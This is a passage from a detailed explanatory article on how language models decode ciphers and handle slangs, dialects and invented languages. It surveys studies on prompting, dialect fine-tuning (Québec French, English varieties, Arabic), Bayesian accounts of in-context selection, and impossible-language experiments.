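The content of a message mattered as well as the rule. With a shift of thirteen, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" It decoded only 13% of scrambled ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The researchers explain this with Bayes' rule:

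P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how probable the answer is as text. A model that had mastered the cipher would give every wrong answer a first factor of zero, so the second wouldn't matter. Suppose instead that a model has half-learned the cipher, and the first factor is ten times larger for the right answer than for a wrong one. If the wrong answer is a hundred times more probable as English, the model will give it ten times the probability of the right answer.

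Similarly, a standard sentence is usually more probable than its dialect equivalent, so a model that hasn't learned the dialect form well will tend to write the standard one.

### What reasoning changed

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason step by step before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1 and found that the gap between common and rare rules largely disappeared. On ordinary sentences, o1 decoded a shift of twelve about as well as a shift of thirteen, and it wrote Pig Latin and its rare counterpart about equally well.

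But when the task was made harder with less probable sentences, o1 was again more accurate with the common shift than with the rare one. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare cipher, even where it was equally accurate on both.

Far stronger reasoning models have appeared since, so these percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do. The more lasting result is that reasoning helped most with rules a model can state and apply one letter at a time. Much of a dialect doesn't follow such rules. For example, a model can't derive the Mainz word *Schimmes* from standard German *Hunger* by reasoning.

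### Rules that no corpus contains

At least some text on the web uses Pig Latin and ciphers. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) wrote rules that almost certainly don't appear there and described them in plain English, without examples. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a base version of Llama, and Qwen with and without reasoning.

In one test, the prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English, called them the building blocks of a new language, and instructed the model to write a story in that language. A control prompt used the same list but asked for a story in ordinary English. The rare pairs typically made up 57% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's stories with the first prompt, compared with 0.2% with the control. OLMo and Qwen with reasoning showed similar contrasts. These models were therefore following the instruction, not just repeating unusual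 letters from the prompt. The base version of Llama showed no reliable difference between the two prompts.

This is good evidence that a model can move far from familiar text, but weak evidence that it can write a new language. The score is a count of letter pairs and doesn't measure whether the story means anything, so a page of random pairs from the list would score very well.

In another test, which did have right answers, the models had to translate under several constraints on vocabulary, word endings and word order. In the harder version, the answer shared no characters with the prompt. The task was difficult for all the models, but some produced a few exact matches. These answers can't have come from memory, as with the enciphered French used to test whether GPT-4o-mini could apply a grammar book.

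### Polari, verlan and Nadsat

Cants and fictional slangs replace words but keep most of the grammar. Polari was a cant of British actors, sailors and gay men, with words from Italian, Romani, Yiddish and other sources. Linguaphile Magazine's *POLARI* translates "Bona to vada your dolly old eke" as "Nice to see your pretty old face". Verlan, a French slang, reverses syllables, so *français* becomes *céfran*. Nadsat, from *A Clockwork Orange*, takes many words, such as *droog* for "friend", from Russian.

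No published study seems to have tested how well a language model understands or writes any of these three. The closest evidence comes from other slangs, and nearly all of it is about understanding.

Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, asked four models to define English queer slang. For two of the models, they checked 50 answers by hand in each of two conditions. When given only the word, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was correct in 70% of answers and Llama 4 Scout in 64%. Many of the errors gave the word's ordinary meaning, such as the animal for "bear". When the models were told that the word was queer slang and shown it in a sentence, Claude was correct in 100% of answers and Llama in 90%. Both models worked out the meaning of *lesbotorium* from its sentence, though neither could define it from the word alone.

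Claude's result is harder to interpret because a separate check suggested that the model had memorised around 60% of the example sentences, which came from Urban Dictionary. The reference definitions came from elsewhere, so Claude can't simply have recited them, but it had probably seen plenty of similar material.

Context helped even more with the language of an extremist forum. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 define terms from a forum for incels, men who blame women for their lack of a partner. Human experts judged 44.7% of the definitions correct when the prompt contained only the term and a definition of in-group language, and 90.3% when it contained full instructions and ten posts that used the term.

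The forum's users build many of their words from a few parts. About 40% of the 1,401 terms that the experts confirmed contain one of seven parts, such as *-cel* or *-maxx*. Llama correctly interpreted *looksmaxx* as improving one's appearance, but misinterpreted *roping*, which means suicide on this forum, as forming romantic relationships. As in the Mainz dialect, a model can decode a word made of familiar parts more easily than one with an arbitrary meaning.

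These studies told the models which word to explain. A reader of a real cant first has to notice that a word is unusual, and some codes use only ordinary words. In Chinese restaurant reviews, "newspaper eat" can mean "not tasty" because "not tasty" sounds like "newspaper eat" in Chinese when said quickly. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) collected 7,744 reviews and found that even strong models often failed to detect such expressions.

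An older experiment did test writing in a fictional language. The Tamarians of *Star Trek* speak in references to their own legends, so "Darmok and Jalad at Tanagra" means "We should work together". Jansen (2021), in *Picard understanding Darmok*, trained T5, an early language model, on 456 sentence pairs. The model then translated English into Tamarian with 76% accuracy, but only for utterances already in the collection, so the task was closer to choosing a known phrase than to composing a new one.

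### What a fair test of a cant would need

A test of Nadsat would first have to account for memorization. *A Clockwork Orange* is famous and readers have compiled glossaries of its slang, so a model might recall whole phrases. One solution is to make a second version of the slang, as McCoy and colleagues did for Pig Latin, by replacing every Nadsat word with an invented one of the same meaning. The tester would ask for new passages in both versions, with and without a glossary in the prompt. If a model wrote good Nadsat without a glossary but needed one for the invented version, it must have learned the Nadsat words in training. If it wrote both equally well with a glossary, it can use a new slang from a word list alone. The tester should also compare how often slang words occur in the model's passages and in the novel, since a model could use every word correctly but use too many of them.

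A program that reversed every word would not produce verlan, because speakers alter only content words and often shorten the result. A post on the language blog MPI TalkLing cites a report that young people learn verlan words in batches, without much attention to the process that generates them. According to LINGUIST List's *Fun Fact*, speakers also have strong intuitions about which words are acceptable, and they drop words that become too mainstream. A fair test would therefore score established words separately from new ones, include words that appeared after the model's training cutoff, and ask current speakers to judge any words the model invents.

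Polari has few living speakers, so a tester would have to rely mostly on recordings and written sources. Even its name has several spellings, including *palare* and *parlary*, and a scoring program should accept all of them. Polari reached a mass audience through the 1960s radio comedy *Round the Horne*, but the scripts might contain far more slang than people used in conversation, so a model that matched their rate might overuse it.

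## Training a model further on a small dialect corpus

Further training changes a model's weights, so its effects last beyond a single prompt. A full training pipeline for a dialect has three stages:

1. *Continued pretraining* is more next-token prediction, this time on dialect text such as novels, transcripts and forum posts.
2. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on example answers in the dialect.
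3. *Preference or reward training* makes some answers more probable than others, using either pairs of better and worse answers or a program that scores whatever the model writes.

Many projects use only one or two of these.

### Adapters

Training all of a model's weights takes a lot of memory, so small projects often use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). This method freezes the original weights and trains a small *adapter* beside them. Most of a model's weights form large tables of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix W that the developer wants to adjust, the adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

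adjusted matrix = W + (α / r) × B × A

Here r is the *rank*, the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a fixed number that sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B and A together contain 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 numbers, which is 1.6% of W. However, an adapter of rank 32 can change W in only 32 independent directions.

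### Continued pretraining on Québec French

Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained adapters for nine open models from 2024, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on 30 million tokens of Québec French. The main test measured how often the models chose the right meaning for 4,633 regional expressions, with ten definitions to choose from for each.

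CroissantLLM, a small French and English model, gained the most. The table shows its scores on the expressions and on a reading test in general French. (Both are macro-F1, which averages the F1 for each possible answer, here out of 100.)

| Training text | Regional expressions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 56.2 |
| Formal only (literature, Wikipedia, news) | 35.7 | 37.7 |
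| Half formal, half informal | 33.7 | 40.8 |
| Half and half, 60 million tokens | 33.8 | 43.5 |
| Informal only (mostly forums and social media) | 28.2 | 38.9 |
| All sources except literature | 28.3 | 35.2 |

Doubling the amount of text barely raised scores, but leaving out the literature removed most of the gain. The literary texts date from 1800 to 1960 and the test expressions came from collections of regional language, so the books probably contain many of those expressions. Training on informal text alone lowered the scores of eight of the nine models, though forum posts might have been more useful on a test of current slang.

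The two models with the best starting scores, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, got slightly worse even with formal text, by 1.4 and 2.2 points. They may have already learned most of what the corpus offered during pretraining. But every model was trained with the same adapter settings, which Khan and colleagues caution may have been too restrictive for the larger ones.

CroissantLLM's reading comprehension score fell after training, but the model may have developed a bias towards one answer rather than lost the ability to read. The test has only 178 yes-or-no questions. Half of the answers are "yes", so a model that always gave the same answer would score 33. CroissantLLM scored close to that after training, and it did little better than guessing before.

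Next-token prediction gives clearer evidence of a cost. After training on formal text, CroissantLLM's perplexity on standard French rose from 8.3 to 9.9. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.)

Mixing general French back in, as half of the training text, raised the reading score again, to 50.1, without lowering the score on regional expressions. *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Khan, Saidani and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment on the same corpus that did not mix in general French. Reading scores fell in all three models, although the average over four general French tests rose in two of them.

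Both studies tested understanding only. Whether the models also wrote better Québec French is unknown.

### Dialect text made by rules

Supervised fine-tuning needs requests paired with dialect answers, and few such datasets exist. One solution is to convert standard-language answers into dialect automatically. *Multi-VALUE* (2022) does this for English, using grammatical rules taken from the linguistics literature and checked by native speakers. For example, it can put verbs that describe a state in the *-ing* form, changing "I like this" to "I'm liking this", a construction that is pervasive in Indian English.

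The rules don't work on every sentence. According to *EnDive* (2025), a benchmark of five English dialects, the program's success rate varied by dataset and dialect. *EnDive* instead used GPT-4o to rewrite the text, giving it three example sentences from eWAVE for each dialect. A language model can convert almost any sentence, but its mistakes and stereotypes then become training data. Rules are easier to inspect, but eWAVE catalogues grammar, so rules based on it will miss most local words, such as the Australian "arvo" for "afternoon".

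### DiaLLM

Painter, Srirag and colleagues ran the most complete experiment on English in *DiaLLM* (July 2026). They took Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B through all three stages to get them to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English.

Continued pretraining used the International Corpus of English, a set of matching collections of speech and writing from different countries. The 18 available collections contained 19.9 million tokens after cleaning. Training on this text updated all the models' weights, without adapters. Only a small part of the text came from the target countries, with 1.6 million tokens from India, 1.0 million from Great Britain and 0.7 million from Australia. No collection was specifically Northern British. Much of the corpus is also fairly formal, such as legal proceedings and academic writing, where dialect grammar is rare.

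This stage also lowered all three models' scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Qwen fell from 70.0 to 55.9, Gemma from 48.7 to 41.0 and Llama from 46.5 to 45.4. Qwen later recovered to 74.2 after training on pairs of dialect and standard answers. Those pairs don't teach reasoning, so Qwen probably never lost the ability, though it's unclear why its score fell.

The researchers started from an existing dataset of requests, each with a better and a worse answer. They used Multi-VALUE to convert the better answers into each target variety, then applied supervised fine-tuning to a separate copy of each model for each variety. Some conversions failed, leaving about 18,400 examples for Indian English, 15,400 for Northern British and 11,800 for Australian.

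The last stage compared three methods:

- *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) used pairs of answers with the same content. One was the converted dialect version and the other the standard original, and training made the dialect version more probable relative to the original.
- *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) scored four of the model's answers to each prompt and compared them with each other, as in the reinforcement learning that helped small models use dictionaries for unseen languages.
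- *Group sequence policy optimisation* (GSPO) used the same scores but weighted its updates by the probability of the whole answer, where GRPO works token by token.

A parallel "broad" version of the pipeline fine-tuned the models on the ordinary answers and then applied these methods without targeting a single variety.

### A reward for dialect features

GRPO and GSPO both needed an automatic score for dialect. The team trained a classifier that reads an answer and estimates, for each feature on a list from eWAVE, the probability that the answer contains it. The lists had 20 features for Australian English, 30 for Northern British and 38 for Indian. The dialect score D adds up these probabilities and takes a natural logarithm:

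D = ln(1 + p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

The full reward also includes two automatic measures, M₁ and M₂, of how closely the answer keeps the meaning of a reference answer:

R = 0.8 × D + 0.1 × M₁ + 0.1 × M₂

Before adding the three parts, the program rescales each one by subtracting its recent average and dividing by its standard deviation.

Suppose the classifier is certain that an answer contains exactly three features. Then D = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A fourth feature raises D to ln 5 ≈ 1.61, a gain of 0.22. Each later feature adds less, and the tenth adds only about 0.10. If the standard deviation of D is also 0.22, the fourth feature raises the rescaled score by 1 and the reward by 0.8. Both meaning scores would have to fall by four standard deviations to cancel that gain. A model can therefore get a higher reward by adding a feature even if the answer becomes much less faithful to the reference.

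The reward has no target rate for dialect features, so adding another one always raises the score, even if speakers rarely use it. The researchers tried weights of 0.50, 0.66 and 0.80 for the dialect score and chose 0.80 because it gave the most stable training, not because speakers liked the results.

GRPO reached the highest dialect score in all three models, but the gains were tiny. Llama's average score rose from 1.54 after fine-tuning to 1.60 after GRPO. Without the logarithm, the sum of the probabilities rose from about 3.7 to about 3.9, or roughly a third of one feature.

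Painter and colleagues also counted dialect markers with a program that was not used in training. This table shows markers per 1,000 tokens, averaged over the three varieties.

| Model | Fine-tuning only | + DPO | + GRPO | + GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.50 |
| Qwen | 2.34 | 2.32 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Gemma | 2.36 | 1.79 | 1.69 | 1.44 |

In Llama and Qwen, the method with the highest dialect score produced the fewest markers. The classifier was trained on sentences that Multi-VALUE had converted and was weak on rare features. GRPO may have reinforced wordings that the classifier wrongly scored as dialect. But the counts come from only 25 prompts, and the program misses many features, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

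### How speakers judged the results

For each variety, two native or near-native speakers compared Llama's answers to the 25 prompts, everyday questions such as what to eat on a lazy Sunday. They chose the answer that sounded more dialectal; the study did not ask which answer they preferred. The percentages below exclude ties.

| Comparison | Australian | Indian | Northern British |
|---|---|---|---|
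| Dialect fine-tuning sounded more dialectal than an ordinary instruction-tuned version | 48% | 84% | 87% |
| GRPO for one variety sounded more dialectal than broad GRPO | 34% | 71% | 85% |
| GRPO sounded more dialectal than dialect fine-tuning alone | 46% | 55% | 38% |

Fine-tuning on rule-generated text was enough to produce recognisable Indian and Northern British English. The Australian judges noticed no consistent difference, perhaps because the answers contained so few Australian markers. A program that counts dialect markers found at least one in 38% of the answers from models trained for Indian English, 10% for Northern British and 3% for Australian. The Australian rules also cover constructions such as "drive slow" and "she was like", which are common in many other varieties and so don't make a text sound Australian.

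A model's output can be recognisable as a dialect and still sound unnatural. One of Qwen's Northern British answers recommends advice that helps people "make decisions that align with me core values". The possessive "me" is authentic, but the rest sounds like corporate writing.

In a final task, the judges saw answers from all three methods and picked the most dialectal one. DPO won for Indian English with 50% of the votes and for Northern British with 52%, while GSPO won for Australian with 36%. The study reports that GRPO, despite its high dialect score, came last for all three varieties.

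This ranking is weak evidence because the reported agreement was low. It was 40% for Northern British, 24% for Australian and 12% (three of 25 prompts) for Indian, while two people choosing at random among three answers would agree a third of the time.

The published agreement figures for the fine-tuning comparison can't be right. About 36 of the 50 judgements for Indian English favoured dialect fine-tuning, so the two judges, who saw the same 25 pairs, must have agreed on at least 11 (44%), but the paper reports 28%. The labels of two tasks may have been swapped, since the 64% reported for another task would fit. The vote counts are lopsided enough to support the finding for Indian and Northern British English, though each had only two judges.

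Microsoft's Phi-4, used as an AI judge, rated the dialect fine-tuned model's output as more Northern British than the ordinary version's in only 32% of comparisons, while people did so in 87%. When Phi-4 also received the eWAVE features for the variety, its figure rose to 60%.

The experiment also suggests that the dialect came mainly from fine-tuning. In the models trained for Indian English, dialect markers were almost absent after continued pretraining on twenty million tokens of real English, and became common only after fine-tuning on about 18,400 answers converted by Multi-VALUE's rules. The models therefore seem to have learned those rules more than Indian English itself. Continued pretraining may still have prepared the models for fine-tuning, but every dialect version went through it, so the study can't show whether it was necessary.

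### Two systems for Arabic

A small dataset can change how a model answers. In *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM*, Barmandah (2025) trained an adapter for ALLaM, a Saudi model, on 5,466 synthetic requests and answers. Half were in Hijazi, the dialect of western Saudi Arabia, and half in Najdi, from the centre. One version was trained on requests with a tag naming the dialect, and another on requests without the tag.

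| Version | Answers classified as Gulf Arabic | Average probability of Modern Standard Arabic | Overlap between answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM before training | 48% | 33% | 0.02 |
| Adapter, no tag | 81% | 9% | 0.60 |
| Adapter, with tag | 84% | 6% | 0.66 |

The trained models' answers shared many more phrases with each other (last column). A small synthetic dataset may have taught the models stock expressions along with the dialect. But the share of distinct two-word sequences rose, so there is mixed evidence on whether the answers became less varied.

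The classifier can't distinguish Saudi from other Gulf dialects, and it seems to label text as Gulf Arabic too readily. It gave that label to 66% of the answers from an ordinary Llama 3.1, yet native Saudi speakers gave that model only 28% for dialect correctness. They gave the tagged adapter 69%, which is good evidence that it writes better Saudi Arabic than Llama does. The speakers did not rate ALLaM before training, so the size of the improvement from training is uncertain.

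Some of the improvement probably comes from drawing out dialect knowledge the model already had. In the steering experiments, just asking ALLaM for Saudi Arabic raised its dialect score, and a few thousand pairs are too few to teach a whole dialect. The test requests also came from the same synthetic collection as the training data, which makes the task easier than real conversation.

For the Maastricht system in the 2026 AMIYA competition, Alali and Issam trained two adapters for each dialect, one on sentences people had written in the dialect and one on translations between English and the dialect. They merged the two with TIES, a method that discards the smallest changes in each adapter and, where the adapters change a weight in opposite directions, keeps only the direction with the larger total change. The model then generated 20 candidate answers to each prompt, and a program selected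 the one with the highest ADI2, the score for writing in the right dialect.

The table shows the effect of each step for Moroccan Arabic.

| Version of Jais 2 | ADI2 | Translation from English (chrF++) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.18 | 31 |
| Adapter for dialect text | 0.44 | 33 |
| Adapter for translation | 0.26 | 42 |
| Merged adapters | 0.38 | 44 |
| Merged, best of 20 candidates | 0.51 | 40 |

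Training on plain dialect text mostly helped the model sound Moroccan, while training on translations mostly helped it convey the right meaning. The merged version kept most of both benefits. The gain from choosing among candidates is less convincing, because ADI2 was used both to select the answers and to grade them. Picking the highest of 20 scores will raise the average score even if the answers are no better, and here the translations became less accurate. Generating 20 candidates also makes the system several times slower.

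Human ratings confirm that a system with a high ADI2 can still give poor answers. In Syrian and Saudi, where the system beat every other entry on ADI2, people rated how well it followed instructions at only 1.15 and 1.12, compared with 1.97 in Moroccan. The paper doesn't state the scale, but if it starts at 1, as such scales usually do, the Syrian and Saudi answers almost never did what the user had asked. Translation from Saudi Arabic into English scored 0.03 out of 100, compared with 52 for Syrian, so a lack of data probably wasn't the only problem.

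None of these projects, in French, English or Arabic, trained a 2026 frontier model.

### Regional voices in commercial products

Companies have begun to advertise regional speech. On 16 November 2026, Google added 66 regional voices to its Gemini phone app. In the announcement, *Regional voices are rolling out in the Gemini app* (Joshi, 2026), Google invites users to choose "a natural, local dialect". The voices cover American, British and Indian English, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Indonesian and Korean. The British voices include Geordie (from Newcastle), Scouse (from Liverpool) and Multicultural London English.

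Gemini's new regional voices are accents more than dialects. Keverenge (2026), in *Google expands Gemini's voice options with 66 new regional accents*, reports that Google worked with native speakers on pronunciation, pitch and rhythm, and mentions no change in words or grammar. Gemini also uses the chosen voice to read its written replies aloud, so a user who picks the Geordie voice will presumably hear standard English in a Newcastle accent. Keverenge contrasts this with Ring, Amazon's doorbell brand, which put local slang into some of the greetings it recorded for Scotland.

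Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, a speech model from September 2026, lets developers set the accent, pace and emotion of generated speech (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor*). The model reads out a script, so any dialect words have to be in the script.

The launch coverage of the 66 voices cites no independent test of how authentic they sound. It notes that the app doesn't label the voices by region and that asking Gemini which accent it is using doesn't help. Gemini has also had trouble keeping to one accent during a conversation, and Google has not said whether the update fixes this.

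## What the failures show about how models generalise

A language model could handle a variety that hardly occurs in its training data in at least four ways:

- *Recall*: the model repeats strings that were frequent in its training text.
- *Analogy*: it treats a new case like the most similar cases it has stored.
- *Rules*: it has abstracted a general pattern and applies it to any word of the right kind.
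- *Selection*: it learned many varieties in training, and the prompt only determines which of them it uses.

An invented verb, such as "to blick", can help show how a model has learned habitual "be". A model limited to recall might write "he be doing too much", but never "he be blicking". A model that works by analogy could write "he be blicking", because "blicking" looks like "running" and "working", but it would use "be" less readily after subjects that rarely come before it in the training text. A model that had learned the rule would use "be" after any subject, as long as the meaning was habitual.

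| Account | Rare features | New words | Languages absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Only in familiar phrases | No correct forms | Nothing usable |
| Analogy | In sentences like familiar ones | Follow the closest known words | Works where the language resembles a known one |
| Rules | Wherever the grammar allows | Follow the general pattern | Works if the model can infer the rules or receives them |
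| Selection | As often as in the learned variety | Depend on how the model learned the variety | The model uses the closest variety it has learned |

Recall, analogy and rules describe how a model has learned a variety. Selection describes how the model comes to use one, so it can be true alongside any of the other three.

### Selection as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out the mathematics of selection. They assume that a hidden *concept* shapes every training document. A short biography, for instance, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model must infer the concept from the words so far, and it can do the same with examples in a prompt. If the concept is a variety, the prediction is

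P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | variety, prompt) × P(variety | prompt)

The symbol Σ means that one adds up the results for all the varieties the model has learned. The output is thus an average over known varieties. The weight of each depends on how well it fits the prompt and on its prior probability, which reflects how common it was in training:

P(variety | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | variety) × P(variety)

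Suppose the prior odds of a dialect against the standard are 1 to 10,000, and each sentence in the prompt is 20 times as likely under the dialect as under the standard. Each sentence multiplies the odds by 20, so after three sentences they are 8,000 to 10,000, a probability of about 44%.

| Dialect sentences in the prompt | Odds of dialect to standard | Probability of dialect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
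| 1 | 20 to 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 400 to 10,000 | 4% |
| 3 | 8,000 to 10,000 | 44% |
| 4 | 160,000 to 10,000 | 94% |
| 5 | 3,200,000 to 10,000 | 99.7% |

Most of the switch happens within two sentences, which would explain why five examples were enough to change Command R+'s Arabic. The factor of 20 is generous, though, because a sentence like "I went home" is about as likely in African American English (AAE) as in standard English and so barely changes the odds.

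A strong default to the standard delays the switch to dialect only slightly. If post-training made the dialect a thousand times less probable at the start, the model would need only two or three more sentences of dialect to switch. Yet Arabic models often answered in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) even when the prompt was entirely in dialect. The selection account can explain this if post-training has taught the models a kind of conversation in which the user writes dialect and the assistant writes the standard. Any amount of dialect from the user is consistent with that kind of conversation. Only a dialect answer is evidence against it, and the examples for Command R+ contained dialect answers.

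A test on AAE shows how far context moves a model. For *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), researchers had Gemini translate 17,479 AAE tweets into standard English. They split both versions into an opening and a continuation, then asked six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters which continuation suited a given opening. In one set of 2,000 pairs, Microsoft's Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation 11% of the time after a standard opening and 39% after an AAE one, a fivefold rise in the odds. The other five models moved in the same direction, but none reached 50%. (On the full collection, Gemma 3 chose AAE after an AAE opening 63% of the time.)

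The paper's figures show that models partly adapt to the input dialect when given only part of a tweet, although the paper concludes that they default to the standard regardless of dialect. This default may also be weaker than it appears, because Gemini wrote the standard continuations while people wrote the AAE ones, and text written by one language model is probably easy for others to predict.

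Xie and colleagues proved that, in their artificial setting, predictions approach the best possible ones as examples accumulate, if the concepts differ enough. They also trained small models on artificial data built from hidden concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and the hidden concepts were crucial. It is less certain that large commercial models work this way. A strictly Bayesian model's predictions should not drift on average when it adds its own generated examples to the prompt. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate this requirement, so the formula is best treated as an approximation.

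### When the right variety is not among the choices

The proof also assumes that the model has learned the prompt's concept. A variety the model never learned has a prior of zero, which stays zero however many times it is multiplied by 20. The weights of the learned varieties must add up to one, so the weight goes to whichever of them fits best, even if it fits poorly.

Suppose a model hasn't learned the Mainz dialect but has learned a neighbouring one, and each Mainz sentence is three times as likely under that neighbour as under standard German. If the prior odds of the neighbouring dialect against standard German are 1 to 10,000, ten Mainz sentences raise them to 59,049 to 10,000, a probability of 86%. More examples make the model more certain of the wrong dialect, and they give it a Mainz word like *Schimmes* only if the prompt contains that word.

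Real models can do more than this. For example, they can look up Kalamang words in a dictionary and use them in a translation. *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* tested GPT-3.5 on made-up languages by listing words and their meanings in the prompt, then asking for the word for a meaning that wasn't listed. GPT-3.5 generalised more systematically when the parts of the words corresponded to parts of the meaning. Because the languages were made up, it can't have selected them from its training data.

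The selection account makes clear predictions about which languages a model will fail on only if "variety" means something specific, such as Egyptian Arabic. A defender could argue that the model learned a more general concept in training, such as "combine the parts of the words in this list", and that may well be true. But if any ability can count as a learned concept, the account no longer predicts which languages will cause failures.

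### Invented words: analogy or rules

A test can show whether a model generalises by analogy or by rule only if it uses words absent from the model's training data and a pattern with exceptions. If the pattern has no exceptions, analogy with the most similar training words and the general rule lead to the same answer.

*Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-J, an open model from 2021, favours *-ity* or *-ness* when forming English nouns from unfamiliar adjectives. Adjectives in *-able* usually take *-ity*, as in "availability", and those in *-ish* take *-ness*, as in "selfishness". Adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* vary. The researchers generated 50 adjectives for each of the four endings, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and checked that none occurred in GPT-J's training corpus.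 They recorded which of the two possible nouns GPT-J gave the higher probability.

They also fitted two much simpler programs to the same corpus. One extracted rules, and the other stored known adjectives and gave each new adjective the most common ending among similar words. Each program had one version that counted every distinct word once and another that counted every occurrence. The table shows how often the better version of each program agreed with GPT-J.

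| Ending of the invented adjective | Rule program | Analogy program |
|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| *-ish* | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| *-ive* | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| *-ous* | 65.7% | 70.3% |

For the invented word "pepulative", the rule program predicted *-ity* because that is the usual ending after *-tive*. The version of the analogy program that counted every occurrence of a word predicted *-ness*, because "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the corpus and "manipulativity" only 26 times. GPT-J also predicted *-ness*.

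Analogy has only a small advantage here. The difference for *-ive* is not statistically significant, and guessing would produce about 50% agreement. A second test gives stronger evidence that GPT-J stores individual words. GPT-J favoured the attested noun over its unattested rival by a wider margin when the attested noun was frequent, even for endings that almost always take *-ness*. A model that applied a rule afresh each time would show the same margin for frequent and rare words.

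Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J uses no rules for these nouns. The frequency effect doesn't establish this, because it was measured on words from GPT-J's training data. A model could store those words and still apply a rule to new ones.

The comparison with people is more relevant to dialects. Twenty-two English speakers chose between possible nouns for the same invented adjectives, and the analogy program matched their choices best when it counted each distinct word once. GPT-J's choices were closer to those of the version that counted every occurrence. GPT-4's choices matched the majority's on only 44% of the *-ive* words and 40% of the *-ous* words, no better than guessing.

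If models learn dialects in the same way, a few very frequent phrases could dominate what they learn. A song lyric that appears on thousands of web pages would count thousands of times, whereas a person would treat it as one example. This could contribute to the narrow patterns that Dunlap and McCoy found in generated AAE, such as an excess of "it ain't" in text that never contained "she ain't". Nobody has tested this. One test would be to give a model invented verbs and compare how readily it uses habitual "be" with them after common and uncommon subjects. A model that had learned a rule should show no difference, provided the meaning is habitual in both cases.

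The amount of data also matters across languages. In a *wug test*, a model must give a form of an invented word, such as the plural of "wug". *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* reports that the size of a language's community predicted success on this test better than the complexity of its grammar did. Larger communities generally write more text. The result fits generalisation by analogy to stored examples, but a model also needs examples to infer a rule.

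### Impossible languages

Noam Chomsky and other linguists have argued that language models learn real languages no more easily than languages no human could acquire. The claim matters for minority varieties because a model with some bias towards natural grammar should need less text to learn a natural dialect than an arbitrary code.

In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim by training GPT-2 small on altered versions of English. They trained it from scratch, so it had no earlier variety to select. One version shuffled each sentence at random, and another used a fixed but arbitrary order for each sentence length. Others reversed all or part of each sentence. A counting version removed the ending from verbs and placed a singular or plural marker four words later, so "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf" followed by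 the singular marker.

GPT-2 predicted ordinary English best throughout training and the randomly shuffled version worst. The version that placed a marker by counting words from the verb was only slightly harder to predict than a control with the marker next to the verb. A closer test showed that GPT-2 did learn to predict the marker in the right place, though less confidently than in the control. This looks more like a learned rule than analogy between words, because the marker's position depends on a count and not on which words come in between.

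Kallini and colleagues attribute the advantage of English to *information locality*, which means that words that help to predict each other tend to be close together. Critics have questioned both the finding and its explanation. Ziv, Lan and Chemla repeated the experiment with English and eight other languages in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025). In most cases, GPT-2 learned the altered version as easily as the real language, and sometimes more easily. Bowers and Mitchell argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that the difficult versions are just more complex or random. This is a strong objection to using the random shuffle as evidence, because shuffling destroys information that no learner could recover.

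The choice of comparison matters too. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025), Kallini and Potts, two of the original researchers, acknowledge Tim Hunter's argument that discussions of locality must also consider how words group into phrases.

*Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (McInnerney, Storks and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of unequal complexity. It trained GPT-2 on artificial languages of six symbols, in which the nearest symbols gave no information about the next one and the useful information was two to nine positions back. Each language had a control with equally predictable sentences but with the related symbols side by side. GPT-2 eventually came within 1% of the best possible score on every language, but it learned more slowly as the distance grew.

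For minority varieties, how much text a model needs to learn a pattern may matter as much as whether it can eventually learn it. If a model needs more text to learn relationships between distant words, a small corpus may not be enough. However, most dialect features involve neighbouring words, so this bias should seldom be an obstacle.

Model size might also explain the disagreement. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned larger models on altered English. This table shows how much higher their perplexity was on the altered English than on the matching control.

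| Alteration | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
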